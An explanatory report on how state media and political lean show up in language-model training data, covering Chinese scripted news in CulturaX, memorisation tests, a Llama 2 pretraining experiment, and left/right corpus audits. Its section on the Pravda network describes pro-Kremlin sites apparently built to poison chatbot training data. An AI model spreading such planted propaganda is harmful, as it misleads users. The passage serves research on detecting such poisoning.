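The General Services Administration, which negotiates contracts that many agencies use, has moved towards a looser standard. Will (2026), in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*, reports that technology companies objected to parts of its draft clause, including the "unbiased AI principles". The final version took effect on October 19 as a temporary measure, and *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* explains that formal rulemaking will follow. Will (2026), in *GSA issued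 an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, reports that the ban on partisan judgements is gone and that contractors must instead make "reasonable efforts" to design and train models that answer factual questions accurately and objectively.

The government can still test models for bias, "unsolicited ideological content" and anything else it chooses. Contractors must also report, within seven days, any material change that significantly increases bias in a model's outputs. This duty is easier to meet than a general duty to be neutral, because a contractor can use the old version of the model as the reference, giving both versions the same test and comparing the results.

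China regulates training data more directly. Its interim measures on generative AI, which have applied to services for the Chinese public since August 2023, require developers to use lawful sources and to improve the truth, accuracy, objectivity and diversity of their data. They also forbid content that incites people to subvert state power and require services to uphold "core socialist values". A technical standard from 2024, which became a national standard in November 2025, requires developers to check each source before collecting data from it. They must reject the source if more than 5 per cent of its content is illegal or harmful, a category that includes forbidden political content.

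The Chinese standard thus uses a list of forbidden content instead of a reference mix. The rule can also remove much permitted text, because it excludes an entire news site if 6 per cent of its articles are forbidden. Compared with the web as a whole, a corpus that fully complied with the standard would be biased against the government's critics.

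## Tracing text of known political origin through datasets and models

A researcher can measure how much of a corpus a particular government wrote without deciding what a fair mix of political views would be. The researcher needs only a list of the government's texts and a way to recognise copies of them. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) used such a list to trace Chinese state-coordinated media through an open corpus, then looked for signs of it in commercial chatbots. Their paper, *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, appeared in *Nature* and reports six studies.

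### Scripted news in an open corpus

The Chinese government writes news articles and makes newspapers print them with light changes. Four of the researchers had already identified many of these scripted articles for *The decade-long growth of government-authored news media in China under Xi Jinping* (2025), by linking leaked propaganda directives to millions of newspaper articles. SCCEI's *Speaking with One Voice*, a summary from a Stanford research centre, reports that about 10 per cent of the homepage articles on the popular commercial portal Sina.com between 2012 and 2019 were scripted. Over 60 per cent of scripted text concerns nationalism and politics, and another fifth covers crime and crises. Because commercial outlets also carry scripted articles, a developer who excluded every official news site would still collect copies.

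The list for the *Nature* paper contains 530,694 scripted articles and 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, a study app linked to the Communist Party. Waight and colleagues compared it with CulturaX, an open collection that combines five sets of crawled text and holds 189.5 million Chinese documents. *How much Chinese state coordinated media appears in LLM training data?*, a page on the paper's companion website, explains the method. Software splits each document into words and counts every sequence of five consecutive words. For two documents with counts *u* and *v*, the similarity is

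Σ *uᵢvᵢ* / (√Σ *uᵢ*² × √Σ *vᵢ*²),

where *i* runs over all the sequences. The result is 0 if the documents have no sequence in common and 1 if they contain the same sequences in the same proportions. A document counts as a match if its similarity to a listed article is at least 0.2.

That threshold is fairly low. Suppose no sequence occurs twice in a document. Two articles of 400 sequences each would match if they shared 80. A web page that reproduced a 400-sequence article in full would match even if the article made up only 4% of the page.

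About 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64 per cent of the Chinese part of CulturaX. That is roughly 41 times the number from Chinese Wikipedia and 16 times the number from Baidu, a Chinese company that runs an online encyclopaedia. The rate was much higher for political subjects, reaching 24 per cent among documents that mention plenums, the meetings of the Communist Party's Central Committee.

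These figures show that CulturaX contains a large amount of the text, but not that the text is more common in CulturaX than on the Chinese web as a whole, because nobody has run the same comparison there. Wikipedia gives a sense of scale but is not a neutral baseline, since the Chinese government blocks it and few people on the mainland can edit it. Some of the matches may also come from text that criticizes the scripted articles, because a blog post that quotes one at length to mock it contains the same sequences.

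### Phrases that commercial models can complete

CulturaX is not the corpus of any particular commercial model, and companies could have removed state media from their own, undisclosed corpora. Waight and colleagues therefore looked for memorised text in commercial models. A model that was trained on the same passage many times can sometimes continue it almost word for word.

They used a statistical procedure to choose 2,000 distinctive phrases, half from state-coordinated media and half from general text in CulturaX. They gave each model the first half of a phrase and compared its continuation with the real ending. To do this, they counted the single-character insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one into the other, then divided by the length. They treated a phrase as memorised if the result was below 0.4, so a 20-character ending could contain up to seven errors.

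Waight and colleagues tested five models from OpenAI and Anthropic, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus. The models completed 3 to 10 per cent of the state media phrases, at least as often as they completed the general ones. The general phrases provide a baseline for ordinary Chinese web text, which the models almost certainly trained on. If companies had filtered out state media, the models should have completed the state media phrases less often than the general ones.

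Still, official Chinese prose is repetitive, and a model could learn a stock phrase from speeches or schoolbooks without training on any of the listed articles. *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025) addresses the general problem. Whether a text was "in" the training data also depends on the definition. One common definition includes any text that shares a run of *n* words or word fragments with the data. A few shared words are enough when *n* is small, but only an exact copy counts when *n* is the length of the whole text.

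A failure to complete a phrase is even harder to interpret. Models missed at least nine in ten of the state phrases and did no better on the general web text, so a miss is weak evidence about whether a text was in the training data.

The paper spent almost a year and a half in review, and by the time it came out, the companies had retired most of the models in it. The researchers repeated the analyses on newer models. *Memorization Evidence*, a page on the companion website, covers ten of these, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, and reports that newer and larger models complete more of the phrases. Part of the increase may come from changes in the test. The newer models could write up to 256 tokens instead of 64, and the scoring now accepts a match anywhere in the output, so a long answer has more chances to contain one. These changes do not affect the comparison between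 state and general phrases within a single model, and models still tend to complete state phrases more often.

### Adding state media to a model

Text in a corpus may have no noticeable effect on a model's answers. To test for an effect, Waight and colleagues gave Llama 2 13B, an open model from Meta, additional pretraining on Chinese documents. They trained separate versions on scripted news, other news from state-controlled outlets, and general web text from CulturaX. They then asked each new version and a version without the extra text the same questions about Chinese leaders, institutions and politics, and recorded which answer was more favourable to the Chinese government. If the extra text made no difference, each new version would give the more favourable answer about half the time.

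The model retrained on only 6,400 scripted articles gave the more favourable answer to Chinese-language questions in nearly 80 per cent of comparisons. When asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy, the original version called it "an autocratic country". After retraining on 64,000 articles, the model replied that China is a democracy and mentioned "people's democracy".

*How state coordinated media exposure during pretraining shapes model responses* compared scripted news with other state media and general web text. All three made the answers more favourable, scripted news the most and general web text the least. Some of the shift therefore came from training on more Chinese text, and the rest from something particular to state media. It is less clear why general web text had any effect, but it contains some scripted articles and lacks much of the criticism that censors removed.

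The effect carried over to other languages. It was largest in those with similar writing systems, such as Japanese and traditional Chinese, because the model processes some of the same characters in both. It was weaker in English.

The 80 per cent figure measures how often an answer became more favourable, not by how much, so a slightly warmer tone counts the same as a reversal. The researchers also urge caution because a model is more strongly influenced by the documents it trained on last. The experiment also used undiluted scripted news, whereas in CulturaX 6,400 matching documents would be scattered among about 390,000 Chinese ones. It shows that scripted news can shift a model's answers, but not how far the amount in a normal corpus would shift them.

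### The same question in Chinese and in English

Most Chinese state media text is in Chinese, so if commercial models were trained on a lot of it, their answers should be more favorable to China's government in Chinese than in English. The fourth and fifth studies tested this prediction.

In the human evaluation, nine annotators compared pairs of GPT-3.5 answers without knowing which language each had come from. They rated the answer to the Chinese prompt as more favourable to the Chinese government in 75.3 per cent of comparisons. For questions unrelated to China, the result was no different from chance, which makes it unlikely that the model is just more polite or positive in Chinese.

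Language models judged a larger set of answers. Software translated each answer into the other language so that a judge could read both in the same language. The Chinese answer was judged more favourable in 68.8 per cent of pairs for Claude Sonnet, 72.6 per cent for GPT-3.5, 84 per cent for GPT-4o and 88.2 per cent for Claude Opus (Fortune, 2026).

Researchers who write their own questions may happen to choose ones that produce the effect they expect. The fifth study therefore took real people's questions from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and from Chinese question-and-answer sites. These questions produced the same pattern.

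It also held for all nine newer models in *Model Audit*, each of which answered 828 political questions in both languages. This time a panel of six models judged the answers. Several of the judges were also being tested, and any slant they share would affect the verdicts. The rerun excludes questions that a model refused to answer in either language, which removed more than a fifth of the questions for Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

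The Chinese-English gap uses a model's own English answers as the reference, so a model with the same slant in both languages will look balanced. DeepSeek V4 Pro showed only a modest gap, with its Chinese answers about China winning 59 per cent of comparisons against its English ones. But its English answers already described China's political system as "whole-process people's democracy", an official slogan. In a separate comparison between models, DeepSeek V4 Pro was the most favourable to China in both languages, with about 40 times the odds of the average model.

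A gap between languages could also have causes other than pretraining. Developers may have collected different post-training data for Chinese, or trained the model to be more tactful with readers who seem to be in China. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that Western models answered questions about Taiwan worse in Chinese than in English. It suggests censorship as one cause, but also notes that mainland China has about 60 times Taiwan's population and that Taiwan's strict copyright law may keep local text out of training data. It did not test these explanations. The difference in population would make mainland views dominate Chinese web text to some extent even without censorship.

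### Thirty-seven countries

In the last of the six studies, Waight and colleagues looked beyond China. They chose 37 countries where at least 70 per cent of the speakers of the main language live in the country, so that its government strongly influences what people write in that language. They asked models about each country's leaders and institutions in English and in the local language, and compared the results with the World Press Freedom Index, a yearly rating of how free each country's media are.

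In countries with less press freedom, the local-language answer was more often the more favourable one. In countries with a free press, the answers differed little between languages, and in a few the local-language answers were slightly less favourable than the English ones. *Cross-National Audit* reports the same relationship for newer models, although refusals make some of them hard to compare. DeepSeek V4 Pro refused a third of the questions, while GPT-5.5 refused 2.5 per cent.

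This is a correlation across a few dozen countries, and press freedom is correlated with many other things. Countries without a free press may also be poorer or have less text online, and models may produce less careful text in their languages. The judges also relied on machine translation, which is likely to be worse for Turkmen than for a major European language.

In Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*, an article for a general audience, the researchers say that no single study could prove their claim and that their case rests on the studies combined. Together, the studies do rule out some alternative explanations. China's rules for generative AI cannot explain the results for the models that OpenAI and Anthropic offer elsewhere, because the rules do not apply to them. A peculiarity of the Chinese language would not explain the pattern in other countries.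 The Llama experiment also shows that the proposed cause can produce the effect.

The size of the influence remains unknown. It could be measured by training two models from scratch on CulturaX, one with the 3.1 million matching documents and one without, and comparing their answers to the same questions. This would be expensive, but it would test the documents at their actual share of the dataset rather than undiluted.

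### State media from other countries

If state control shapes models through their training text, state media should make up a noticeable part of the text in the affected languages. To measure this, Li, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, took the outlets in State Media Monitor, a database that rates how much control governments have over state and public media, and extracted every page from those sites in FineWeb and its multilingual counterpart, FineWeb-2. They found 118 million articles in 114 languages, or 58 million not counting copies repeated across crawls.

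| Language | Pages from state media | Share of those from controlled outlets |
|---|---|---|
| Uyghur | 17.8% | 58.5% |
| Belarusian | 7.8% | 59.9% |
| Norwegian Nynorsk | 7.7% | 0% |
| Serbian (Latin script) | 7.0% | 95.5% |
| Khmer | 6.8% | 85.1% |
| Arabic | 5.3% | 83.3% |

"State media" here includes independent public broadcasters, which is why Norwegian appears in the table. In languages with little text online, a handful of outlets can supply a large share of the training text. The state media share is 1.0 per cent for Russian and only 0.2 per cent for Chinese, because both languages have so much other text.

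The Chinese figure is about an eighth of the 1.64 per cent that Waight and colleagues found. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different corpora, but much of the gap probably comes from the difference in method. Searching by website finds what state outlets publish on their own pages. It misses scripted articles on commercial portals, which text matching is designed to catch.

In English, controlled outlets' share of state media pages rose from 39 per cent in 2013 to 93 per cent in 2025, mostly because pages from public broadcasters nearly disappeared. State media as a whole fell from 0.36 to 0.19 per cent of English pages over the same period. Multiplying the figures shows that controlled outlets rose from about 0.14 to 0.18 per cent of all English pages, while independent ones fell from 0.22 to about 0.01 per cent. Li and colleagues attribute the steep fall in 2024 to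 publishers that began to block crawlers.

The result also depends partly on the labels. Li and colleagues applied State Media Monitor's 2025 ratings to every year. Those ratings moved the US Agency for Global Media, which runs Voice of America and Radio Free Asia, from independent to controlled. As a result, 58 per cent of American state media pages count as controlled, whereas none would have under the previous year's ratings. With the 2022 ratings, controlled outlets' share rises from 33 to 82 per cent. The controlled category also includes both Radio Free Asia and Xinhua, China's state news agency, so a high share of controlled media does not show which government's views a corpus favours.

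Knowing a text's country of origin helps more. For a case study of the war in Ukraine, Li and colleagues used 215,984 English articles from Russian-controlled outlets and only 4,066 from Ukrainian ones. The Russian articles say that Crimea "rejoined" Russia, while the Ukrainian articles say that Russia annexed it.

### Pro-Kremlin sites in Common Crawl

Waight and colleagues found no evidence that governments had set out to influence language models. The Pravda network is probably an exception. This group of pro-Kremlin websites mainly republishes posts from Telegram channels and articles from Russian state media, and has published more than 3.7 million articles. The Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), part of the Atlantic Council think tank, considers the network almost certainly intended to shape chatbots' answers.

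For *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), DFRLab searched Common Crawl for the Pravda network's English-language site. The search would have found 37 articles in November 2024, and by November 2025 there were about 40,000. A single Common Crawl release has roughly 2 billion pages, so 40,000 articles equal only one page in 50,000 of one release. They could matter more on narrow subjects that few other sites write about.

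The lab could not test whether any model had learned from these pages. It used the base version of Llama 3.1 405B because few base models of that size are public, but that model's training data end in December 2023, before most Pravda articles existed. The lab therefore gave the model the opening sentences of older propaganda and checked whether it produced the rest.

The model reproduced a January 2023 article from RT, the Russian state broadcaster, almost word for word. The article repeated a false story about American biological laboratories in Ukraine, and Common Crawl had archived the article at least 17 times that year. But the lab could not get the model to reproduce anything from Reliable Russian News, a site belonging to the Russian operation Doppelgänger, although Common Crawl held nearly 10,000 of its pages. Meta may have filtered the site out, or its articles may have appeared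 too few times for the model to memorise them.

A network of Chinese public relations firms known as Glassbridge left little trace because its pages load their text with a script that Common Crawl does not run. The copies that DFRLab examined were empty. Press releases on the same sites were ordinary text, and the model could reproduce one from a Chinese state broadcaster about a documentary on the Iraq War.

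The lab concludes that propaganda has already compromised training data and predicts that the Pravda pages "will almost certainly skew future LLM responses". The conclusion is fair if it means that some propaganda has reached at least one model. However, the lab reports individual cases without comparing them with a set of ordinary articles, and a model that can reproduce an article has not necessarily changed in its other output on the subject.

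Tests of finished chatbots do not establish whether the network's claims entered their training data. ISD, which researches extremism and disinformation, notes that some studies found chatbots repeating the network's claims up to 33 per cent of the time, while its own study found that chatbots rarely cited links to the network. Many chatbots also search the web while answering, so a repeated claim may come from a page the chatbot has just read rather than from its training data.

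Separate 2026 research on data poisoning found that text planted on the web can survive both crawling and curation. An archive search is therefore a reasonable early warning, but only a search of the finished corpus can show what a developer kept.

### What matching cannot find

Matching finds only copies of listed texts, so it misses scripted articles that were never linked to a leaked directive. It also misses columns whose writers restate the official line from memory. Replacing every fifth word of an article with a synonym breaks every sequence of five words, so its similarity to the original falls to zero even though the argument is unchanged. The 1.64 per cent in CulturaX could therefore easily be too low as a measure of how much text repeats the government's position.

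A list of texts is even less useful for detecting censorship, because the deleted text is not in the dataset to be matched. Suppose people post 1,000 comments about a local official, 300 of them critical, and censors delete 250 of the critical ones. The critical share falls from 30 per cent to under 7 per cent. A corpus that includes the remaining 750 comments leans heavily towards the official, yet every comment is genuine and none matches a government script. *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs* (Ahmed, Knockel and Greenstadt, 2025) uses the term "censorship bias" for the effect of training a model on the text that remains, including text whose writers censored themselves.

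To see what is missing, a researcher needs a similar collection that the censors did not control. *Censorship of Online Encyclopedias* (Yang and Roberts, 2021) compares Chinese Wikipedia with Baidu Baike, Baidu's online encyclopaedia. Reviewers check every edit to Baidu Baike before it appears, editors must register their real names, and entries on sensitive subjects such as national leaders may cite only government media. Baidu Baike has no entry on the activist Chen Guangcheng or on the "June 4th Incident", the name used in China for the 1989 Tiananmen Square crackdown. When Yang and Roberts tried to create an entry on the events of June 1989, the site returned an error.

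Yang and Roberts then examined word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers based on the contexts in which it appears. Words that appear in similar contexts get similar numbers, so researchers can measure whether "democracy" is closer to "stability" or to "chaos". Embeddings trained on the two encyclopaedias with the same algorithm differed markedly on democracy, freedom, protest and Chinese historical events. They also trained classifiers to judge whether news headlines were positive or negative. The training headlines were identical, but classifiers that used different embeddings gave significantly different ratings to headlines about elections, political figures and the Communist Party.

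Besides censorship, the encyclopaedias differ in size and editors, and Baidu Baike had about 16 times as many entries. Chinese Wikipedia is also an incomplete record of what mainland writers would have written. The Chinese government has blocked the whole edition since May 2015. Research on an earlier block found that contributions fell even among editors outside the mainland, who could still reach the site but had lost many of their readers.

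## Audits that count left-leaning and right-leaning documents

Waight and colleagues could trace scripted news because they had a list of it. Nobody has a complete list of left-leaning or right-leaning web pages, so auditors have to judge each document by its content. Haider and colleagues note that hand-labelling is hard to scale even to thousands of articles, and a corpus holds billions of documents. Auditors therefore take a sample and have language models label it.

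### Six datasets, two labellers

Ceron and colleagues audited four datasets behind Olmo 3 and two older corpora: RefinedWeb, used to train Falcon 2, and the Pile, used to train Pythia. To sample a corpus too large to hold in memory, they used reservoir sampling. A program keeps the first *n* documents it reads, then keeps each later document with probability *n*/*k*, where *k* is the document's position in the corpus. Each time it keeps a later document, it discards a randomly chosen one already in the sample. After one pass, every document has the same chance of being in the sample.

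Two language models, Alibaba's Qwen3.5 and Google's Gemma 4, then labelled each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. If one model labelled a document left-leaning or right-leaning and the other labelled it neutral, the final label was the political one. If one labelled it left-leaning and the other right-leaning, the final label was Gemma's.

| Dataset | Model trained on it | Left-to-right ratio |
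|---|---|---|
| Main pretraining corpus | Olmo 3 | 1.77 |
| Material for the second round of pretraining | Olmo 3 | 1.66 |
| RefinedWeb | Falcon 2 | 2.27 |
| The Pile | Pythia | 2.55 |
| Example answers | Olmo 3 | 6.28 |
| Ranked answers | Olmo 3 | 4.46 |

Sampling error hardly affects these ratios. For the main Olmo 3 corpus, the range due to sampling error is about 1.73 to 1.82. However, the ratios count a two-paragraph blog post and a long report equally, although a model trains on far more words from the report.

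The topics in the post-training data may partly explain its high ratios. When Ceron and colleagues grouped the political documents by topic, one common topic among the example answers was characterised by words such as "stereotypes", "inclusive", "discrimination" and "respect". Many of these answers are probably ones in which a chatbot declines to generalise about a group of people. A labeller may class such an answer as left-leaning because it defends a minority, even if the developer included it only to keep the model polite.

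### Stances on eight policies

Ceron and colleagues also used a language model to label documents as supporting or opposing eight policies. The table gives the counts for the two older corpora and the resulting stance scores, which range from −1 (all opposed) to +1 (all in favour).

| Policy | RefinedWeb: for / against | Score | The Pile: for / against | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger environmental protection | 839 / 217 | +0.59 | 1,061 / 313 | +0.54 |
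| Liberal society (civil rights, gender equality) | 2,044 / 641 | +0.52 | 2,697 / 887 | +0.51 |
| Larger welfare state | 658 / 310 | +0.36 | 971 / 447 | +0.37 |
| Open foreign policy | 475 / 307 | +0.21 | 792 / 559 | +0.17 |
| Tighter migration rules | 234 / 280 | −0.09 | 459 / 533 | −0.07 |
| Law and order | 705 / 919 | −0.13 | 1,140 / 1,568 | −0.16 |
| Budget cuts and debt reduction | 287 / 689 | −0.41 | 378 / 1,046 | −0.47 |
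| Free-market economic policy | 397 / 1,153 | −0.49 | 611 / 1,680 | −0.47 |

Ceron and colleagues treat support for the first four policies as left-leaning and support for the last four as right-leaning. By that definition, both corpora contain more left-leaning than right-leaning documents on every policy. The margins vary widely and are smallest for migration and for law and order.

The pattern is almost the same in all four pretraining corpora, with an average correlation of 0.96 between pairs. Post-training data leans the same way, often more strongly. In the Olmo 3 example answers, five of the eight stances are significantly stronger than in the pretraining corpora. In the older example answers for OLMo 2, 304 items supported stronger environmental protection and 9 opposed it.

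Ceron and colleagues tested the stance labels against the 200 documents that two people had read. They measured precision, the share of a classifier's positive labels that are right, and recall, the share of true cases it finds. Averaged over the eight policies, the two models they tried had a precision of 0.77 and 0.78 and a recall of 0.88 and 0.84. Both models had their lowest precision, 0.69, on law and order, so the near-balance on that policy is among the less certain results.

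### How labelling errors change the ratio

The left and right labels matter more for the headline figure. Ceron and colleagues tested them on hand-labelled articles from large American news outlets and on web documents from the 200 that the annotators had read. The lean of each web document was worked out from its stances.

| Test collection | Recall, left-leaning | Recall, right-leaning |
|---|---|---|
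| News articles | 0.59 | 0.75 |
| Web documents | 0.81 | 0.89 |

The labellers missed more left-leaning documents than right-leaning ones in both collections, so a simple count understates the left. Dividing each count by its recall corrects for this. With the recall for news articles, the ratio in the main Olmo 3 corpus becomes

1.77 × 0.75 / 0.59 ≈ 2.25,

and with the recall for web documents it becomes about 1.95. The web figures are probably the better guide because most of the corpus isn't news. But Ceron and colleagues chose those 200 documents for their similarity to statements about the eight policies. A typical political page may be less explicit and easier to miss.

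Recall is only half of the correction. Suppose a corpus contains *L* left-leaning, *R* right-leaning and *N* neutral documents. The number labelled left-leaning is

*a* × *L* + *b* × *R* + *c* × *N*,

where *a* is the recall for left-leaning documents, *b* is the share of right-leaning documents that the labellers mistake for left-leaning ones, and *c* is the share of neutral documents that they mistake for left-leaning ones. Because *N* is so large, the last term matters even when *c* is tiny. The collection of web documents contains no neutral ones, so it cannot show what *c* is.

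In the Olmo 3 sample, the labellers classed about 445,000 documents as neutral, 18,196 as left-leaning and 10,260 as right-leaning. If they mislabelled 1 per cent of neutral documents as left-leaning, those errors would account for about 4,450 documents, or a quarter of the left-leaning count. Removing them would reduce the ratio of left-leaning to right-leaning documents from 1.77 to 1.34.

| Assumption about errors | Ratio in the main Olmo 3 corpus |
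|---|---|
| No errors | 1.77 |
| Recall as for news articles | 2.25 |
| Recall as for web documents | 1.95 |
| 1% of neutral documents wrongly labelled left | 1.34 |
| 0.5% wrongly labelled left and 0.5% wrongly labelled right | 1.99 |
| 1% wrongly labelled right | 3.13 |

If labellers mistake equal numbers of neutral documents for left-leaning and right-leaning ones, the true ratio of left-leaning to right-leaning documents is higher than the measured one, because the mistakes inflate the smaller right-leaning count by a larger proportion. For mistakes to explain the whole imbalance, labellers would have to mistake about 1.8 per cent of neutral documents for left-leaning ones and none for right-leaning ones.

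An error rate of 1 per cent is plausible. Gemma 4 labelled 9 per cent of the neutral news articles as political, and the pair of models must have labelled at least as many, since a political label from either model was enough. The rate for the whole corpus must be lower, because the pair labelled only 6 per cent of all documents as political, including the ones that really were. A recipe, for example, is much easier to recognise as neutral than a news report about an election.

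A rough guess based on the topics of the neutral documents gives a lower figure. Ceron and colleagues sorted 30,000 of these documents, drawn equally from the six datasets, into 100 topics. Casual conversation formed the largest group, followed by programming and arithmetic. A group about government and elections contained 658 documents, or 2.2 per cent. If only documents like these could be mislabelled, and the labellers got 9 per cent of them wrong, the Olmo 3 sample would contain about 1,000 mistakes. Even if every mistake favoured the left, the ratio would still be about 1.7. The true number of mistakes could be higher, because labellers may also mistake text about subjects such as mental health or identity for political text.

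A classifier with high precision on a test collection can have much lower precision on a corpus where left-leaning documents are rarer. Suppose it finds 80 per cent of left-leaning documents and wrongly labels 1 per cent of neutral ones as left-leaning. In a test with 1,000 of each, it gives 800 correct left-leaning labels and 10 wrong ones, a precision of 99 per cent. In a corpus with 40 left-leaning documents for every 940 neutral ones, it gives 32 correct labels and about 9 wrong ones, a precision of 77 per cent.

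An auditor could measure the precision for each side to within about five percentage points by having people read a sample of 400 documents labelled left-leaning and 400 labelled right-leaning. Recall takes more reading to check, because the missed documents are scattered among hundreds of thousands of neutral ones. If 1 per cent of the documents labelled neutral were really left-leaning, a reader would have to go through about 100 to find one.

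### Counting by news outlet

Ceron and colleagues also checked their result without labelling individual documents. They used hand-labelled articles to classify 94 news outlets by lean, then counted the documents from each outlet's website. In the main Olmo 3 corpus, left-leaning outlets supplied 1.09 per cent of all documents and right-leaning outlets 0.20 per cent. Left-leaning outlets supplied 84.6 per cent of the documents from the two groups, compared with 85.9 per cent in RefinedWeb and 79.9 per cent in the material for Olmo 3's second round of training.

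These shares are weaker confirmation than they appear, because 74 of the 94 outlets were left-leaning and only 20 right-leaning. If every outlet had supplied the same number of documents, the left-leaning share would have been 78.7 per cent. The average left-leaning outlet supplied about 1.5 times as many documents as the average right-leaning one in the main Olmo 3 corpus, 1.6 times as many in RefinedWeb and 1.1 times as many in the second-round material. The accompanying statistical tests take the outlet labels as given, so they do not address this imbalance.

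A count by outlet also includes articles that aren't political, such as a left-leaning newspaper's football reports and recipes. In *Political Leaning and Politicalness Classification of Texts*, Volf and Simko (2025) tested a classifier that separates political from non-political text, using a collection of news articles from Common Crawl. The articles were labeled for political lean, so all of them were supposed to be political, but the classifier identified only a third as political. Volf and Simko read examples of the rejected articles and agreed with the classifier in most cases.

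News outlets supply only part of the political text. In the first version of their audit, which covered OLMo 2, Ceron and colleagues found that blogging platforms were the most common source of political documents. Blogs made up a larger share of the right-leaning documents than of the left-leaning ones, and prominent news sites made up a smaller share, so a list of news outlets would miss a larger share of the right-leaning text.

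### Supreme Court cases

An auditor can search a corpus for text on chosen subjects instead of sampling the whole corpus. Xu, Santosh and colleagues did this in *Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?* (2025) for 32 US Supreme Court cases on subjects such as abortion, voting rights and the death penalty. An existing survey had asked at least 1,500 Americans about each case. In one case, the court ruled that states could not ban religious gatherings during the COVID-19 pandemic. About 77 per cent of Republicans agreed, compared with 29 per cent of Democrats.

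For each case, Xu and colleagues searched five open corpora for documents containing keywords or the names of the parties. Meta's Llama 3 70B rated each document from 1 (strongly against the court's decision) to 5 (strongly in favour), or marked it as unrelated. The average rating served as the corpus's position on the case. The researchers then put the survey questions to eight language models, 30 times each, and compared the answers with the corpora and with the public.

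The models matched the corpora better than they matched survey respondents. Two versions of OLMo had correlations of 0.63 and 0.57 with Dolma, the corpus they were trained on, and most models showed no significant correlation with any group of respondents. But Llama 3 70B had a correlation of 0.53 with RedPajama, an open approximation of its training data, and 0.48 with Democrats, and a test for overlapping correlations found no significant difference between the two. BLOOMZ, a multilingual model, matched none of the corpora it was compared with, perhaps because much of its training text was not in English.

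The study measures how well a model's positions match a corpus's positions, not whether the corpus leans left or right. In Dolma, the documents about one voting case had an average rating of 4.42 in favour of a conservative decision that only 29 per cent of Democrats supported. The search terms may explain this rating. The case concerned limits on who may collect other people's completed ballots, and one of the terms was "ballot harvesting", a phrase that critics of the practice use more than its defenders. A search for "ballot collection" might have found documents more favourable to the practice.

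Xu and colleagues found that leaving out a random fifth of the retrieved documents did not significantly change the ratings. This shows that the averages do not depend on a few documents, but the check does not test other keywords. The search also excluded documents longer than about 4,000 words, which left out many court opinions and long reports.

To check the model's ratings, people labelled some of the documents by hand (80 according to the main text, 60 according to an appendix). The correlation between the human and model ratings was 0.68. The correlation between two human raters on a first batch of 20 documents was 0.76, so the model agreed with people nearly as closely as they agreed with each other. Some of the remaining disagreement may be over ambiguous documents.

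### Fifteen topics in C4

*From Data to Model in Bias* (2026) reports an audit of C4, the older cleaned version of Common Crawl, on 15 political topics. Documents on social and cultural topics leaned clearly to the left, especially those on gender equality, LGBTQ rights and abortion rights. Economic topics were fairly balanced.

The audit used equivalence tests, which can provide positive evidence that two sides are close by checking whether the data rule out any difference larger than a chosen limit. An ordinary significance test can miss a difference simply because the sample is small. The audit also corrected for the number of topics, because 15 uncorrected tests at the usual 5 per cent level would have about an even chance of producing at least one false alarm.

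You, Lee and colleagues (2026) also used language models to supply the labels. In the code they released as *Political Bias Detection in Language Models*, they describe an annotation step in which ChatGPT and Claude took on several personas. Asking for the same judgement from several points of view may reduce the influence of a model's usual one. But a conservative persona, for example, is still the model's imitation of a conservative reader, and it could be a caricature.

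The audits agree about social issues but disagree about economics. In both RefinedWeb and the Pile, Ceron and colleagues found about three documents that supported a liberal society for every one that opposed it. They also found almost three documents that opposed free-market policy for every one that supported it, while C4 looked balanced in the other audit. RefinedWeb and C4 both come from Common Crawl, so the choice of topics is a more likely cause than a large difference in their economic text. Ceron and colleagues combined deregulation, privatisation and competition into one policy, so an article that criticises a privatised water company could count as opposing all three. Running both methods on the same documents would show how much of the disagreement comes from the labels.

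### Labellers with a lean of their own

All of these audits use language models to look for a political lean that the models themselves may share. A labeller learned what "left", "right" and "neutral" mean largely from its own training text. If that text treats a left-leaning position as the ordinary one, the labeller may too. *Polar* (2026) measured the preferences of 38 models by comparing the probabilities each model assigned to the different answers to 4,026 multiple-choice items. All 38 leaned left on American political content, but the results on South Korean content were more centred and mixed.

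A left-leaning labeller can undercount left-leaning text. If it places the middle further left than most people do, it will tend to class mildly left-leaning articles as neutral and mildly right-leaning ones as right-leaning. The recall figures from Ceron and colleagues fit this explanation, since the models missed 41 per cent of left-leaning news articles and 25 per cent of right-leaning ones. However, the same gap would appear if the people who labelled the articles placed the middle too far to the right.

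Labels can also depend on details that should not matter. Elbouanani, Dufraisse and Popescu (2025) inserted the names of 1,319 politicians into 450 political sentences and asked seven models how positive or negative each sentence was towards the person named. Their answers for the same sentence varied with the name. In an audit, a labeller with this weakness could label an article about a tax cut differently depending on which president signed the cut.

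Classifiers built for the task have related problems. In *Political Bias Prediction Models Focus on Source Cues, Not Semantics* (2025), Chun, Choi and Kwon found that existing classifiers tended to recognise the news source, even when trained only to predict bias. Such a classifier might do well on articles from familiar newspapers and fail on a blog. Volf and Simko found that models trained on one kind of political text did poorly on others, which is a serious weakness for auditing a corpus that mixes news, forums and chatbot conversations.

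Training a classifier on labels from a language model can pass on the model's errors. *The Promises and Pitfalls of LLM Annotations in Dataset Labeling* (Horych, Mandl and colleagues, 2025) compared two detectors of media bias, one trained on model-made labels and one on human labels. The detector trained on model-made labels had strong recall but was less precise and less robust. Low precision is the more damaging fault in an audit of a mostly neutral corpus.

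Using a second labeller from another company is a sensible check. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* compares how Claude and OpenAI's GPT-5 graded the even-handedness of chatbots' answers. Claude graded some pairs of answers as uneven when GPT-5 did not, possibly because Claude gave more weight to whether both answers were equally substantial and well presented. An auditor can use disagreements like these to choose which documents to read by hand. Agreement is less informative, because two labellers can make the same mistake if every available model leans the same way, as *Polar* suggests for American politics.

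Changing the labeller can also change the result for a single corpus. In an earlier version of their audit, Ceron and colleagues used a Llama model to label documents and found that those in the main OLMo 2 corpus were about evenly split on an open foreign policy. With a newer labeller, they counted 859 documents in favour and 534 against. The audit's main conclusions stayed the same.

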